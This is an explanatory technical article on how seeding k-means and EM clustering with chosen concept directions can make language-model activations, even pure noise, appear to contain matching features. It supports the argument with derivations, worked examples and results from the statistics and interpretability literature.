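# Does clustering model activations from chosen concept directions create features that are not there?

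## Clustering activations from chosen concept directions

Clustering sorts data points into groups whose members lie close together. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, sometimes cluster a network's activations, the numbers it produces between its input and its output, hoping that the groups will correspond to meanings. Popular clustering algorithms such as k-means and expectation-maximization (EM) start from provisional group centres and repeatedly adjust them to fit the data. Software often picks the starting centres at random, but a researcher who already has an idea of what the network represents can choose them, for example one for anger and one for fear. After clustering, the centre that started at "anger" may still point in much the same direction. The more this resemblance is due to the starting point, the weaker the evidence it provides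 that the network has an anger feature.

### Activations and concept directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, for every token at each layer. This vector is the token's activation at that layer. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 2-2B-it, a small open model with 26 layers, in which each activation is a point in 2,304-dimensional space. To get a single activation for a whole text, researchers either average the activations of its tokens or use the last token's activation.

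A concept direction is a vector in the same space that a researcher takes to stand for a named concept. A common way to get one is to run the model on texts that have the concept and on texts that lack it, average the activations in each set, and subtract:

concept direction = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) applies this formula to pairs such as valid and invalid arguments, using activations from the last token before the model's answer. Averaging smooths out differences between individual texts, and subtracting removes what both sets share. If the mean with the concept were (5, 2) and the mean without it (2, 2), the direction would be (3, 0), because the second number is the same in both means.

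The method would hardly work without subtracting some baseline, because activations are not centered on zero. They share a large common component, and two raw activations look alike mostly because both contain it. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) subtracts the mean activation over 100 other words for this reason.

The researcher chooses what to subtract, and that choice changes the result. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes comparing a concept with its opposite (positive sentiment minus negative) from comparing it with its absence (positive minus some reference collection). The two generally yield different vectors under the same name. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling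 each of 171 emotions, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion. They averaged the activations within each story from the fiftieth token on, then averaged across the stories for each emotion. For emotions, this allows a third option, which they used: subtracting the mean across all the emotions. Finally, they removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, enough of them to account for half of its variance.

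The vectors also depend on the texts used to build them. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt such vectors in two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using two sets of stories, one written by each model. It then tested whether the second main axis of the vectors followed human ratings of arousal, meaning how intense an emotion is. The correlation reached 0.45 with the Gemma stories but never rose above 0.21 with the Apertus stories, whichever model read them. So a vector labelled "anger" represents anger as a particular collection of stories presents it, relative to a particular contrast, and it may be a good or a poor approximation of whatever the model computes.

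### One pass of k-means and one pass of EM

A seed is a starting cluster centre that the researcher chooses. Turning a concept direction into a seed takes some care, because a difference of means is a displacement between two points rather than a point where a cluster could be centred. When Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) alter a model's activations in *From Directions to Regions*, they move an activation towards a cluster centre but add a direction to it as an offset. A researcher who wants to use a difference of means as a seed can first subtract the overall mean from all the activations to centre them on zero, and must then choose a length for each seed.

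k-means then proceeds in two steps. It assigns every activation to the nearest seed, and it replaces each seed by the average of the activations assigned to it. That average is the centroid of the cluster. One round of assigning and averaging is a pass, and further passes repeat the two steps from the new centroids until the assignments stop changing.

The length of the seeds comes in through the word "nearest". For an activation h and a seed s, the squared distance is

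|h − s|² = |h|² − 2 h·s + |s|²

where h·s is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The term |h|² is the same for every seed. If all seeds have equal length, |s|² is the same as well, and the nearest seed is simply the one with the largest inner product. Balanov, Bendory and Huleihel (2024), in *Confirmation Bias in Gaussian Mixture Models*, define their k-means pass in this form, with seeds (their word is "templates") of equal length. With unequal lengths, a short seed picks up points that a longer one would win on direction alone.

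EM is the softer procedure, and it rests on an explicit picture of the data. A Gaussian distribution is a bell-shaped cloud of points around a mean. A Gaussian mixture is a set of such clouds with a weight for each: to generate a point, choose a cloud at random according to the weights, then draw a point from that cloud. Someone who has only the points does not know which cloud produced which. EM therefore gives each point a probability of belonging to each cloud, and then recomputes every centre as an average over all the points, weighted by those probabilities. If the clouds have equal weights and the same variance σ² in every direction, and the seeds have equal length, then the probability that activation h belongs to seed s is

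exp(h·s / σ²) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all the seeds)

In EM, each centroid is the average of the activations, weighted by their probabilities of belonging to that seed. An activation that fits one seed far better than the others has a probability close to 1 for that seed, so it counts much as it would in k-means. Balanov and colleagues prove that the EM and k-means passes coincide in the limit as the seeds grow longer. Their EM pass updates only the centroids, whereas a full EM fit usually also re-estimates the clusters' weights and variances.

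Researchers can do this with scikit-learn, a standard Python library. Its *KMeans* routine accepts an array of initial centres and then makes a single run by default, whereas with random starting points it makes ten and keeps the best. *GaussianMixture* similarly accepts initial means for EM. Both routines normally make more than one pass, up to default limits of 300 for k-means and 100 for EM.

### Six points in a plane

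Suppose we cluster the points (3, 1), (1, 3), (−2, 2), (−3, −1), (−1, −3) and (2, −2). They are spaced almost evenly around a circle, with an average of (0, 0), and don't form two visible groups. One seed is at (2, 0) and the other is at (−2, 0). For EM, both clouds have equal weight and a variance of 4.

| Point | Squared distance to right seed | Squared distance to left seed | k-means cluster | EM weight for right seed |
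|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 26 | right | 0.95 |
| (2, −2) | 4 | 20 | right | 0.88 |
| (1, 3) | 10 | 18 | right | 0.73 |
| (−1, −3) | 18 | 10 | left | 0.27 |
| (−2, 2) | 20 | 4 | left | 0.12 |
| (−3, −1) | 26 | 2 | left | 0.05 |

In k-means, the right-hand centroid is the plain average of the first three points, (2, 0.67). In EM, it is the weighted average of all six, (1.57, 0.26). The left-hand centroids have the same coordinates with both signs reversed.

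Seed alignment is the cosine of the angle between a returned centroid and the seed it started from. Cosine is the usual measure of resemblance between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Here the seed alignment is 0.95 for k-means and 0.99 for EM. Cosine ignores length, so it doesn't reflect that the EM centroid is a quarter shorter than the k-means one.

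If the points stay the same but the seeds move to (0, 2) and (0, −2), the upper seed collects (3, 1), (1, 3) and (−2, 2). The k-means centroid of this cluster is (0.67, 2), and the seed alignment is again 0.95. The same six points therefore form either left and right clusters or upper and lower ones, depending on which seeds the researcher chose. More passes of k-means would not change either result, because every point is already nearest to its own centroid. The total squared distance from points to their centroids, which k-means tries to minimise, is 29.3 in both cases, so it does not favour either clustering.

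Six points in a plane are a toy example. A centroid can vary in only two dimensions there, and we would need a proof or a large simulation to know what happens with thousands of points in thousands of dimensions.

### Anger, fear and joy

Suppose a researcher has three concept directions named "anger", "fear" and "joy", and ten thousand model activations of 2,304 numbers each. She subtracts the overall mean, scales the three directions to equal length, runs one clustering pass from them, and gets back three centroids, each with a seed alignment of about 0.6. (The figures are invented.) The cosine between two unrelated directions is the wrong baseline for that 0.6, because each seed selected the activations that were averaged to produce its centroid. Galeone and colleagues put that cosine at around 0.02 in 2,304 dimensions, or one divided by the square root of 2,304, so using it would make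 the alignment look about thirty times higher than chance.

The researcher might take her result to support any of these claims:

1. The centroid that started from the anger seed resembles the anger seed.
2. The activations contain a cluster there.
3. The model uses the anger direction.

The researcher can see from the output that the two vectors resemble each other. A claim that there is a cluster is about the data, and means that activations are more concentrated around that place than they would be if they all came from one distribution without groups. Saying that the model uses the direction is a causal claim that what the model writes next depends on how far its activations extend that way.

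A centroid can resemble its seed even when both of the other claims are false. The six points have no right-hand cluster, and no model produced them, yet the right-hand centroid closely matches its seed. This is not limited to small datasets. Balanov and colleagues prove that one pass of either algorithm returns centroids that correlate positively with their seeds even when the data are pure noise (independent Gaussian values with mean zero and equal variance in every direction). The number of clusters returned also doesn't show how many the data contain, because the researcher sets it by choosing the number of seeds. Scikit-learn's guide *Gaussian mixture models* lists as a drawback of EM that it "will always use all the components it has access to", and illustrates this by fitting five components to data that contain two clusters.

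The cluster may still exist. Shafran and colleagues start from earlier findings that activations bunch together by meaning, and if those findings hold for anger, the researcher's conclusion may well be true. But she needs evidence for it other than the seed alignment.

Evidence that a model uses a direction comes from changing its activations along that direction and observing whether its behavior changes. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and turned the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. They then added an emotion vector to the activations on the tokens naming half of the activities and repeated the questions. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Measuring cosines could not have shown these large effects.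 Van der Ben and colleagues ran no such test on their two open models, so their work doesn't show whether those models use the vectors.

Finding real structure in a model's activations does not guarantee that the model uses it. Galeone and colleagues gave Gemma 2-2B-it fifty questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and fifty matched questions about real things. From the fifth layer on, a linear classifier separated the two sets perfectly, including on held-out questions, and so did the difference between their means. This separation between labelled sets is real structure, though not quite the kind a seeded clustering algorithm looks for. But when the researchers added the difference of means to the activations to make the model refuse the fake questions, it refused fewer of them and invented more answers.

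A model could also use a direction along which its activations form no cluster. Sofroniew and colleagues varied a number in an otherwise fixed prompt, such as the dose of a painkiller the user reports having taken, and the readings along their emotion vectors varied with it. Such a quantity could spread the activations along a line, with many intermediate values and no separate cluster at the "afraid" end.

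## Mathematical results for one pass over pure noise

Independent noise vectors mostly cancel when they are averaged without selection. The average of a million of them is about a thousand times shorter than a typical one and points in no particular direction. Balanov and colleagues (2024 preprint; *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory*, 2025) showed that a centroid of pure noise need not be close to zero when an algorithm chooses which noise to average. They used 12 portraits as seeds and two million images of pure noise as data, each 100 by 100 pixels. After one pass, k-means and EM both returned 12 averages that resembled the portraits.

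The theorems cover an idealised version of this experiment. The seeds are all different but have the same length, the EM pass uses the true noise variance and weights every cluster equally, and the number of data points grows without limit. Under these conditions, both algorithms give a positive seed alignment. The theorems don't determine its size, which depends on the number of seeds, the angles between them and the amount of data.

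### Why the noise does not cancel

In one dimension, noise is a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If one seed is at +1 and another is at −1, k-means assigns the positive numbers to the first seed and the negative numbers to the second. The mean of the positive half of the distribution is √(2/π), or about 0.80, and the average of the first cluster gets closer to this value as the sample grows. It does not approach zero, because the negative numbers that would have cancelled the positive ones are in the other cluster.

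In many dimensions, noise can fail to average out only along the seeds. Balanov and colleagues prove that each centroid converges to a weighted sum of the seeds. Flipping a noise vector along any direction perpendicular to all the seeds doesn't change its inner product with any seed, so the algorithm assigns the flipped vector to the same cluster. The flipped vector is also just as likely to occur, so the two cancel along that direction. With 12 seeds in 4,096 dimensions, the noise averages out in the 4,084 dimensions perpendicular to the seeds and can fail to do so only in the other 12.

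The selection can happen earlier in an analysis. In *Structure from Noise*, Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2025) studied software that scans noisy images and keeps only the patches that correlate strongly with at least one template. They ran it on pure noise and passed the kept patches to a separate classification program that started without templates. The averages it produced still looked like the templates, because the patches had been selected for correlating with them.

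For k-means, part of the resemblance between centroids and seeds follows from arithmetic alone. If the seeds have equal length, k-means assigns a point to the anger cluster only if its inner product with the anger seed is at least as large as with any other seed. The average of these points must then have the same property. Balanov and Bendory (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Initialization Bias in Spherical K-Means*, prove this for data spread evenly over a sphere, but the argument works for any data. A researcher who runs one pass of k-means from 12 seeds of equal length will therefore find that each of the 12 centroids matches its own seed best, whatever the data (apart from ties and empty clusters).

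Scaling the activations to length one before clustering does not help either. Balanov and Bendory study spherical k-means, which uses only the directions of the data and also scales each centroid to length one. Rescaling a noise vector doesn't change which seed it fits best. In Gaussian noise, a vector's length is also independent of its direction, so ordinary and spherical k-means give centroids that point in the same directions, given enough data.

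### A derivation for EM

For EM, a short calculation gives the centroid's limit. Let h be a noise vector with variance 1 in every direction, and let s₁, …, s_L be the L seeds. The EM probability that h belongs to seed k is p_k = exp(h·s_k) / Σⱼ exp(h·sⱼ), where the sum runs over all the seeds.

Write E[…] for an average over the noise. With unlimited data, the centroid that started from seed k is

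c_k = E[p_k h] ÷ E[p_k]

If the probabilities had nothing to do with h, the numerator would be zero. They do depend on h, and Stein's lemma gives the result. For Gaussian noise with unit variance and any smooth function f, it states that

E[f(h) h] = E[gradient of f at h]

In one dimension the gradient is the slope. If f gives more weight to larger values of h, its slope and the weighted average of h are both positive. The lemma follows from integration by parts, because the derivative of the bell curve is the bell curve multiplied by −h.

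To apply it, we need the gradient of p_k. Moving h a little way towards s_k raises the probability of cluster k, and moving it towards competing seeds lowers it. Differentiating gives

gradient of p_k = p_k × (s_k − the sum of p_j s_j over all seeds j)

Averaging this over the noise and dividing by E[p_k] gives the centroid:

c_k = s_k − (the sum of w_kj s_j over all seeds j), where w_kj = E[p_k p_j] ÷ E[p_k]

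The weights w_kj are positive, and they add up to 1 because the probabilities p_j do. So the centroid is the seed minus a weighted average of all the seeds, including that seed. The weight w_kj is large when seeds k and j both have high probabilities for the same points, so similar seeds count for more in the average. The formula also holds for noise of any other variance if EM uses the correct variance.

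The positive alignment follows in one more step. Since the weights add up to 1, the inner product of the centroid with its seed is

c_k·s_k = the sum of w_kj (|s_k|² − s_k·s_j) over all seeds j

The term for j = k is zero. The others are positive, because two different vectors of the same length have an inner product smaller than that length squared. Balanov and colleagues extend the proof to k-means by sharpening the EM probabilities until each is 0 or 1 and checking that the sum stays above zero.

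If the seeds are short compared with the noise, EM barely distinguishes the clusters, and all the weights are close to 1/L. Each centroid is then its seed minus the average of the seeds. This is a problem for concept directions like those of Sofroniew and colleagues, who subtracted the mean across all their emotions when building their vectors. Seeds made this way average to zero, so if they are short, one EM pass over pure noise would return them in almost exactly their original directions.

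### Two seeds

It is tempting to summarise these results by saying that the seeds come back. With two seeds, that is usually wrong. The two weights in the formula add up to 1, so it reduces to

c₁ = w₁₂ (s₁ − s₂)

and the second centroid is the same vector with its sign reversed. What comes back is the difference between the seeds. k-means gives the same direction, because it splits the noise into two halves along the plane midway between the seeds, and the average of each half points straight away from that plane. If r is the cosine between the seeds, then the seed alignment for both algorithms is

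√((1 − r) / 2)

This is 1 for opposite seeds (r = −1), 0.71 for perpendicular seeds (r = 0), 0.63 at r = 0.2 and 0.22 at r = 0.9. Balanov and Bendory derive the same expression for spherical k-means.

Balanov and colleagues illustrated the two-seed result with five million noise images of 150 by 150 pixels. One seed was always a portrait of Einstein, as in a well-known demonstration from electron microscopy. When the other seed was the negative of the portrait, k-means returned clear images of both. When it was an unrelated photograph of a cameraman, the centroid that started from Einstein looked like a mixture of Einstein and the cameraman's negative. When it was the Einstein portrait with a little noise added, so that the cosine between the seeds was 0.99, the centroids looked like noise and Einstein was barely noticeable.

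The centroid in the third case depended on the choice of seeds just as completely as in the first, so the low seed alignment of 0.07 does not show that seeds this similar are safe. The two seeds differed only by the added noise, and k-means reproduced that difference. Likewise, a researcher who uses "anger" and "irritation" as seeds could get a low seed alignment from pure noise and still get a centroid that matches "anger minus irritation" almost perfectly.

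On pure noise, any two seeds of equal length, including two random vectors, produce centroids that are exact opposites. When the seeds are the anger and fear directions, this could be mistaken for evidence that the model represents the two emotions as ends of a single axis.

### More than two seeds

With more seeds, the centroids can stay much closer to them. Suppose there are L seeds of equal length, all perpendicular to one another. No seed is then special, so the formula must subtract every other seed in equal measure, and each centroid points along its seed minus the average of all the seeds. The seed alignment is

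√(1 − 1/L)

which is 0.82 for three seeds and 0.96 for 12. The symmetry argument works for k-means as well as EM. It also covers seeds that are not perpendicular but all have the same cosine r with one another, in which case the alignment is √((1 − 1/L)(1 − r)). Twelve concept directions that share a cosine of 0.5 would therefore have an alignment of 0.68.

So alignment falls as the seeds become more similar. Balanov and colleagues prove a general version of this. If every pair of seeds in one set is at most as similar as the corresponding pair in a second set, then the average inner product between centroids and seeds, weighted by cluster size, is at least as large for the first set. For k-means, this average equals the average, over all the noise vectors, of the inner product with the best-fitting seed. Each noise vector has twelve separate chances of a good fit when the twelve seeds differ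 a lot, but little more than one when they are similar. Unfortunately, a researcher may well prefer clearly distinct concept directions, which produce the largest inner products on noise.

The theorem is about the average, and individual seeds can behave differently. Suppose three seeds of equal length lie in one plane, at 0°, 45° and 90°. With k-means, the middle seed gets the noise between 22.5° and 67.5° in that plane, and its centroid points at exactly 45°. The seed at 0° gets everything from 22.5° down to −135°, so its centroid points halfway between, at about −56°. Its seed alignment is 0.56, but its cosine with the seed at 90° is −0.83. If those two seeds were "anger" and "joy", the centroid that started from anger would be better described as "the opposite of joy", although it must still fit the anger seed better than either of the other seeds.

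Balanov and colleagues also show that the centroids closely reproduce the seeds, with alignment approaching 1, if the number of seeds and the dimension both grow and the seeds become close enough to perpendicular. For EM it is enough that the inner products between seeds approach zero, but for k-means they have to shrink somewhat faster. The dimension must grow because a space of fixed dimension cannot hold an unlimited number of nearly perpendicular directions. In simulations with 40, 100 and 300 dimensions, they generated the seeds by randomly rotating one vector, and the correlation between centroids and seeds approached 1 as they added seeds.

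In a fixed dimension, Balanov and Bendory find that adding seeds can have the same effect for another reason. If the seeds are spread at random over a sphere, each one claims a smaller and smaller patch of it, and a centroid cannot point outside its own patch. They prove that with K seeds in d dimensions, the average squared angle between centroid and seed shrinks at least as fast as

K^(−2/(d−1))

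Doubling the number of seeds halves this bound in three dimensions but lowers it by only about 0.03% in 4,096 dimensions. The result therefore matters mainly when activations are reduced to a few dimensions and then clustered with many seeds. With a dozen seeds in the full space, the important factor is how close the seeds are to perpendicular.

### A k-means example in 4,096 dimensions

The theorems assume unlimited data, but a researcher has a limited number of activations. The example below estimates what one k-means pass produces with a realistic number of them. It is a calculation from the formulas above, not a published result. The data are pure noise with variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, and the 12 seeds are perpendicular and have length 1.

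A typical noise vector has a length of √4,096 = 64. Its inner products with the 12 seeds are 12 independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and k-means assigns it to the seed with the largest inner product. The largest of 12 such draws is 1.629 on average. So the average of the points in a cluster has an inner product of 1.629 with that cluster's seed, however many points there are.

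We also need the length of the centroid. With unlimited data, the seed alignment is √(11/12), or 0.957, so the length must be 1.629 / 0.957, which is about 1.70. The square of this is 2.895. With M data points, each cluster contains about M/12 of them, and averaging so few leaves some noise in all the other directions. The leftover noise adds about 4,096 × 12/M to the squared length. It adds nothing, on average, to the inner product with the seed. The seed alignment is therefore about

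1.629 / √(2.895 + 4,096 × 12/M)

| Data points | Points per cluster | Seed alignment | Centroid length | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83 | 0.23 | 7.21 | 1.27% |
| 10,000 | 833 | 0.58 | 2.79 | 0.19% |
| 100,000 | 8,333 | 0.89 | 1.84 | 0.08% |
| 1,000,000 | 83,333 | 0.95 | 1.72 | 0.07% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.96 | 1.70 | 0.07% |

The cosine between two unrelated directions in this space is typically around 0.016. With 1,000 points, the alignment is already about 14 times larger, and with 100,000 it is more than 50 times larger. Collecting more data therefore makes noise look more like a finding, not less as it usually would, because the part of the centroid that comes from the seeds stays the same while the remaining noise shrinks. The two parts are equally large at about 17,000 points.

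The last column is the share of the data's total variance that the clusters account for, which is the squared length of the centroids divided by 4,096. This share falls as the number of points grows, while alignment with the seeds rises. The 1.27% at 1,000 points is mostly leftover noise, since a random split of those points into 12 groups would account for more than 1%. With unlimited data, the clusters account for 0.07% of the variance, and their centroids have an alignment of 0.96 with the seeds.

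In the theorems, adding seeds brings each centroid closer to its seed, but with a fixed number of points it also leaves fewer points in each cluster, which limits the effect. For 10,000 points, the same calculation gives an alignment of 0.47 with two perpendicular seeds, 0.58 with 12, and only 0.36 with 100. A fall in alignment as seeds are added therefore does not rule out noise.

In the earlier example, a researcher's anger, fear and joy seeds gave alignments of about 0.6. If her ten thousand activations were pure noise and her seeds were perpendicular, the expected alignment would be 0.64, slightly higher than what she found.

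### The length of the centroids

The lengths of these centroids are often a warning that their directions are misleading. A k-means pass produces the same centroids whatever the length of the seeds, provided all the seeds have the same length. If the researcher in the 4,096-dimensional example had scaled her seeds to 64, to match the activations, the centroids would still have a length of about 1.70 with unlimited data. They would point almost the same way as the seeds but be nearly 38 times shorter.

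Pure noise cannot produce long centroids from a moderate number of seeds. When K clusters each get an equal share of the noise, Balanov and Bendory show that no centroid can be longer than

√(2 ln K)

standard deviations of the noise in one direction, given unlimited data. This is 2.23 for 12 seeds and only 3.72 for a thousand. The reason is that a centroid's length is the average position of its points along one line, and the noise along any line follows a bell curve. A cluster with a twelfth of the points can't do better than to contain the top twelfth of that curve, whose average is 1.84. Perpendicular seeds, at 1.70, come fairly close to this.

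Real clusters can lie much further from the mean than the centroids that pure noise produces. Suppose the data formed 12 separate clouds, each centred 20 standard deviations from the overall mean in the direction of one seed. One pass would return centroids with a length of about 20 and an alignment close to 1. Pure noise gives a similar alignment, 0.96, but the centroids from the clouds would be more than ten times as long and would explain about 9% of the variance instead of 0.07%.

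With EM, comparing the lengths of centroids and seeds is less reliable. Balanov and colleagues prove that as the number of nearly perpendicular seeds grows, EM centroids converge to the seeds in both length and direction, so noise alone can make both agree. But the result requires a great many seeds unless they are short. The proof replaces the sum in the denominator of p_k with its expected value, which is accurate only when the number of seeds is much larger than exp(|s|²), where |s| is the seed length in standard deviations of the noise. A few dozen seeds are enough at length 1, but the number must be well above 8,000 at length 3 and well above 70 billion at length 5. In practice, long seeds make EM behave like k-means. With two perpendicular seeds, an approximation in the same paper gives centroids of length 0.53 for seeds of length 1 and 0.79 for seeds of length 10, compared with 0.80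 for k-means.

Checking a centroid's length requires its length before any rescaling and an estimate of the noise, such as the typical length of the centred activations divided by the square root of their dimension. The check must also allow for leftover noise, which made the centroids in the table four times too long at 1,000 points.

Real clusters can lie close to the overall mean, so a short centroid doesn't prove that there are no clusters. A long centroid rules out pure noise, but data without clusters can still produce one. For example, if activations vary ten times as much along one direction as along the others, splitting them along that direction gives centroids ten times as long.

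## Mathematical results for repeated passes, unequal variance and weak signals

Researchers usually repeat the two steps of k-means until the assignments stop changing. Whether the extra passes correct a poor starting point depends on how the data vary and how many points there are relative to dimensions. On noise that varies equally in every direction, k-means can stop after one pass and keep the direction of its seeds. If the data vary more in some directions than in others, further passes move the centres away from the seeds and towards the directions of greatest variance, which need not contain clusters either. With few points in many dimensions, k-means may stop almost immediately even when the data contain obvious clusters.

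### When the second pass changes nothing

With 12 perpendicular seeds of equal length and unlimited pure noise, each centroid after one pass equals its seed minus the average of all the seeds, scaled by a factor that is the same for every cluster. The centroids therefore have equal lengths, and k-means assigns each point to the centroid with which it has the largest inner product. Subtracting the same vector from every seed shifts all of a point's inner products by the same amount, and rescaling multiplies them all by the same positive factor, so the largest stays the largest. Every point therefore stays in its cluster, the second pass returns the same centroids, and the seed alignment remains 0.96 however long the algorithm runs. The same argument applies to any seeds of equal length whose pairwise cosines are all equal, which includes any two seeds of equal length.

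These centroids form a regular simplex, the shape that generalises the equilateral triangle and the regular tetrahedron. Assylbekov, Legg and Pak (2025), in *Learning Overspecified Gaussian Mixtures Exponentially Fast with the EM Algorithm*, prove that a regular simplex of exactly one size is a fixed point of k-means on pure noise, meaning another pass leaves it unchanged. They also clustered 10,000 noise points in two dimensions, where the three centroids formed a nearly equilateral triangle, and 10,000 in three dimensions, where the four centroids formed a nearly regular tetrahedron. Evenly spaced concept centroids are therefore not a sign that the network has organised the concepts.

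### Unequal variance and power iteration

Suppose the data form a single Gaussian cloud centred on zero, with covariance matrix S. If the coordinate axes run along the cloud's principal axes, S multiplies each coordinate of a vector by the variance of the data along that axis. Suppose k-means starts from two seeds of equal length, and let v be the first seed minus the second. A point h joins the first cluster if h·v is positive.

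For Gaussian data, h is the sum of two parts:

h = (h·v) × Sv / (v·Sv) + remainder

The remainder is independent of h·v and averages to zero. If we average h over the points with positive h·v, only the first part survives, and the centroid is

c₁ = √(2/π) × Sv / √(v·Sv)

The other centroid is the same vector with its sign reversed, so the difference between the centres changes from v to a multiple of Sv. The new centres again have equal lengths, so the same calculation applies to the next pass. After T passes, the difference points along v multiplied T times by S. Numerical analysts call this procedure power iteration and use it to find the direction a matrix stretches most.

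With equal variance in every direction, S multiplies all coordinates by the same number, so the direction of v never changes. Balanov and Bendory solve this case for two seeds. With unequal variance, each pass increases the components of v along the wider axes relative to the others. Suppose the data have variance 25 along one axis and 1 along all the others, and two opposite seeds of length 1 each have a component of size 0.1 on the wide axis. The first pass multiplies that component by 25 relative to the rest.

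| Passes | Seed alignment | Cosine with the widest axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Two passes remove nearly all trace of the seed. The process is much slower when the variances are close. If the wide axis had variance 1.1 instead of 25, the component along it would need about 24 passes to grow as large as the rest, and the seed alignment would still be 0.77 then.

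Running k-means to convergence removes the dependence on the seeds here, but the result still isn't evidence of clusters. The data are one cloud, which k-means has cut in half across its widest axis. Any two seeds lead to the same cut unless their difference is exactly perpendicular to that axis. A researcher who started once from "anger" and "fear" and again from "joy" and "sadness" would get the same two centroids and might well regard the agreement as confirmation. The final seed alignment is also easy to misread. For opposite seeds, as in the table, it equals the cosine between the seeds' difference and the widest axis, so concept directions that happen to lie along wide directions will have high alignment after any number of passes.

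With more than two seeds there is no equally simple formula, but repeated passes still tilt the whole set of centres towards the directions in which the data vary most. For a Gaussian with covariance S, Stein's lemma says that the average of f(h)h is S times the average gradient of f. Each EM centroid is therefore S times a combination of the previous centres, at every pass and for any number of seeds.

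### How slowly EM centres shrink

On pure noise, EM has a correct answer available: both centres should move to zero, where the two clouds coincide and fit the data exactly. It approaches this answer very slowly. Suppose EM fits two clouds of equal weight and known variance 1, starting from centres at distance t on either side of zero. Noise perpendicular to the line between them cancels, so we only need the coordinate h along that line. The probability that a point belongs to the first cloud, minus the probability that it belongs to the second, is tanh(th), and the new distance is

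t′ = E[h tanh(th)]

For small values, tanh(x) is close to x − x³/3. The average of h² is 1 and the average of h⁴ is 3, so

t′ ≈ t − t³

A centre at 0.1 moves to 0.099. Wu and Zhou (2019), in *Randomly initialized EM algorithm for two-component Gaussian mixture achieves near optimality*, derive the same rule and explain the slow movement by the shape of the likelihood, the measure of fit that EM increases. For a centre at t near zero, the average log-likelihood is only about t⁴/4 below its maximum, so its slope is very small.

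The rule implies that 1/t² grows by about 2 with each pass. After T passes the distance is therefore about

t / √(1 + 2Tt²)

Centres that start 0.1 from zero are 0.058 away after 100 passes and 0.007 away after 10,000. Their directions don't change, so a researcher who looks only at cosines would find them perfectly aligned with their two opposite seeds at every pass. The lengths are more informative, because centres that keep shrinking suggest that the data don't support two clouds. But software usually stops when a pass improves the fit by less than some threshold. With a threshold of 0.001 in the average log-likelihood, EM starting from t = 1 would stop after a few passes, with the centres still about 0.3 from zero.

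The slow decay depends on equal weights. Dwivedi, Ho and colleagues (2018), in *Singularity, Misspecification, and the Convergence Rate of EM*, prove that if the two fixed weights are p and 1 − p, each pass multiplies the length by at most

1 − (1 − 2p)²/2

For weights of 0.3 and 0.7 this is 0.92, so 100 passes reduce the length by a factor of more than 4,000. Assylbekov and colleagues prove a similarly fast improvement in fit for more than two clouds whose centres form a small regular simplex, under a condition on the weights that rules out equal weights. In both cases only the length decays faster, and for two clouds the direction stays the same. *Beyond EM Algorithm on Over-specified Two-Component Location-Scale Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) finds that convergence in the slow case remains slow when the variance is estimated from the data, as it is in most software.

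The EM results so far assume unlimited data. Wu and Zhou show that with n points in d dimensions, sampling adds an error to each pass of about √(d/n) times the length of the centre, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, the error is 0.20 times that length, enough to turn the centre by about 11 degrees in one pass. EM uses the same points every time, so the errors can build up instead of cancelling, and after five or so passes the centre may point somewhere quite different. More data preserves the seed better, as it does for a single pass. With ten million points, the error per pass falls to 0.02 times the length, and the seed direction should last about ten times as long.

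The centres do not shrink to zero on limited data either. Dwivedi and colleagues prove that after roughly √(n/d) passes their length is of the order of (d/n)^(1/4), which is about 0.45 for 100,000 points in 4,096 dimensions if we ignore constants. In one dimension, they also prove that every non-zero fixed point of the algorithm is at least this far from zero, again ignoring constants, with a probability that does not vanish as n grows. A centre that stops moving at a non-zero length is therefore not enough to show that there are two clusters.

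### One template in many positions

*Expectation-Maximization for Low-SNR Multi-Reference Alignment* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2026) analyses many passes of EM in a related imaging problem. The researcher believes that every observation is a noisy copy of one unknown image, shifted by an unknown amount. She supplies a starting template, and EM weights each possible shift of each observation by how well it fits. This is like starting EM from all the shifted copies of one seed, except that the centres must remain shifted copies of each other.

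Their results use the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests), and the phases largely determine where edges and outlines appear. On pure noise with unlimited data, EM keeps every phase of the template exactly, apart from the constant background, for any number of passes, while the magnitudes shrink towards zero. What remains of the template therefore fades, but its outlines stay in place. If the template is weak compared with the noise, a wave that starts with magnitude m has a magnitude of about m / √(1 + 2Tm²) after T passes, the same law as for two clouds.

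The magnitudes may not even fade noticeably. The same authors prove that as the dimension grows, the template stays essentially unchanged over any fixed number of passes if its total energy stays fixed and copies of it shifted far apart become uncorrelated.

The phases drift slightly from the template at each pass. With n observations, the mean squared drift after T passes is at most proportional to T²/n while the template remains faint, and simulations with images of 16 by 16 pixels agree with this. The template therefore lasts for more passes in larger datasets. Using a smaller subset of the observations at each pass made the result less sensitive to the template, and the reconstructions of real signals were about as accurate as with all the data.

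### Why k-means can freeze

The k-means procedure described so far is Lloyd's algorithm, the standard version. With few points in many dimensions, it can get stuck at its first assignment for another reason. Each point is included in the average that defines its cluster's centroid, which pulls the centroid towards that point. In high dimensions, this pull can outweigh the influence of the other points.

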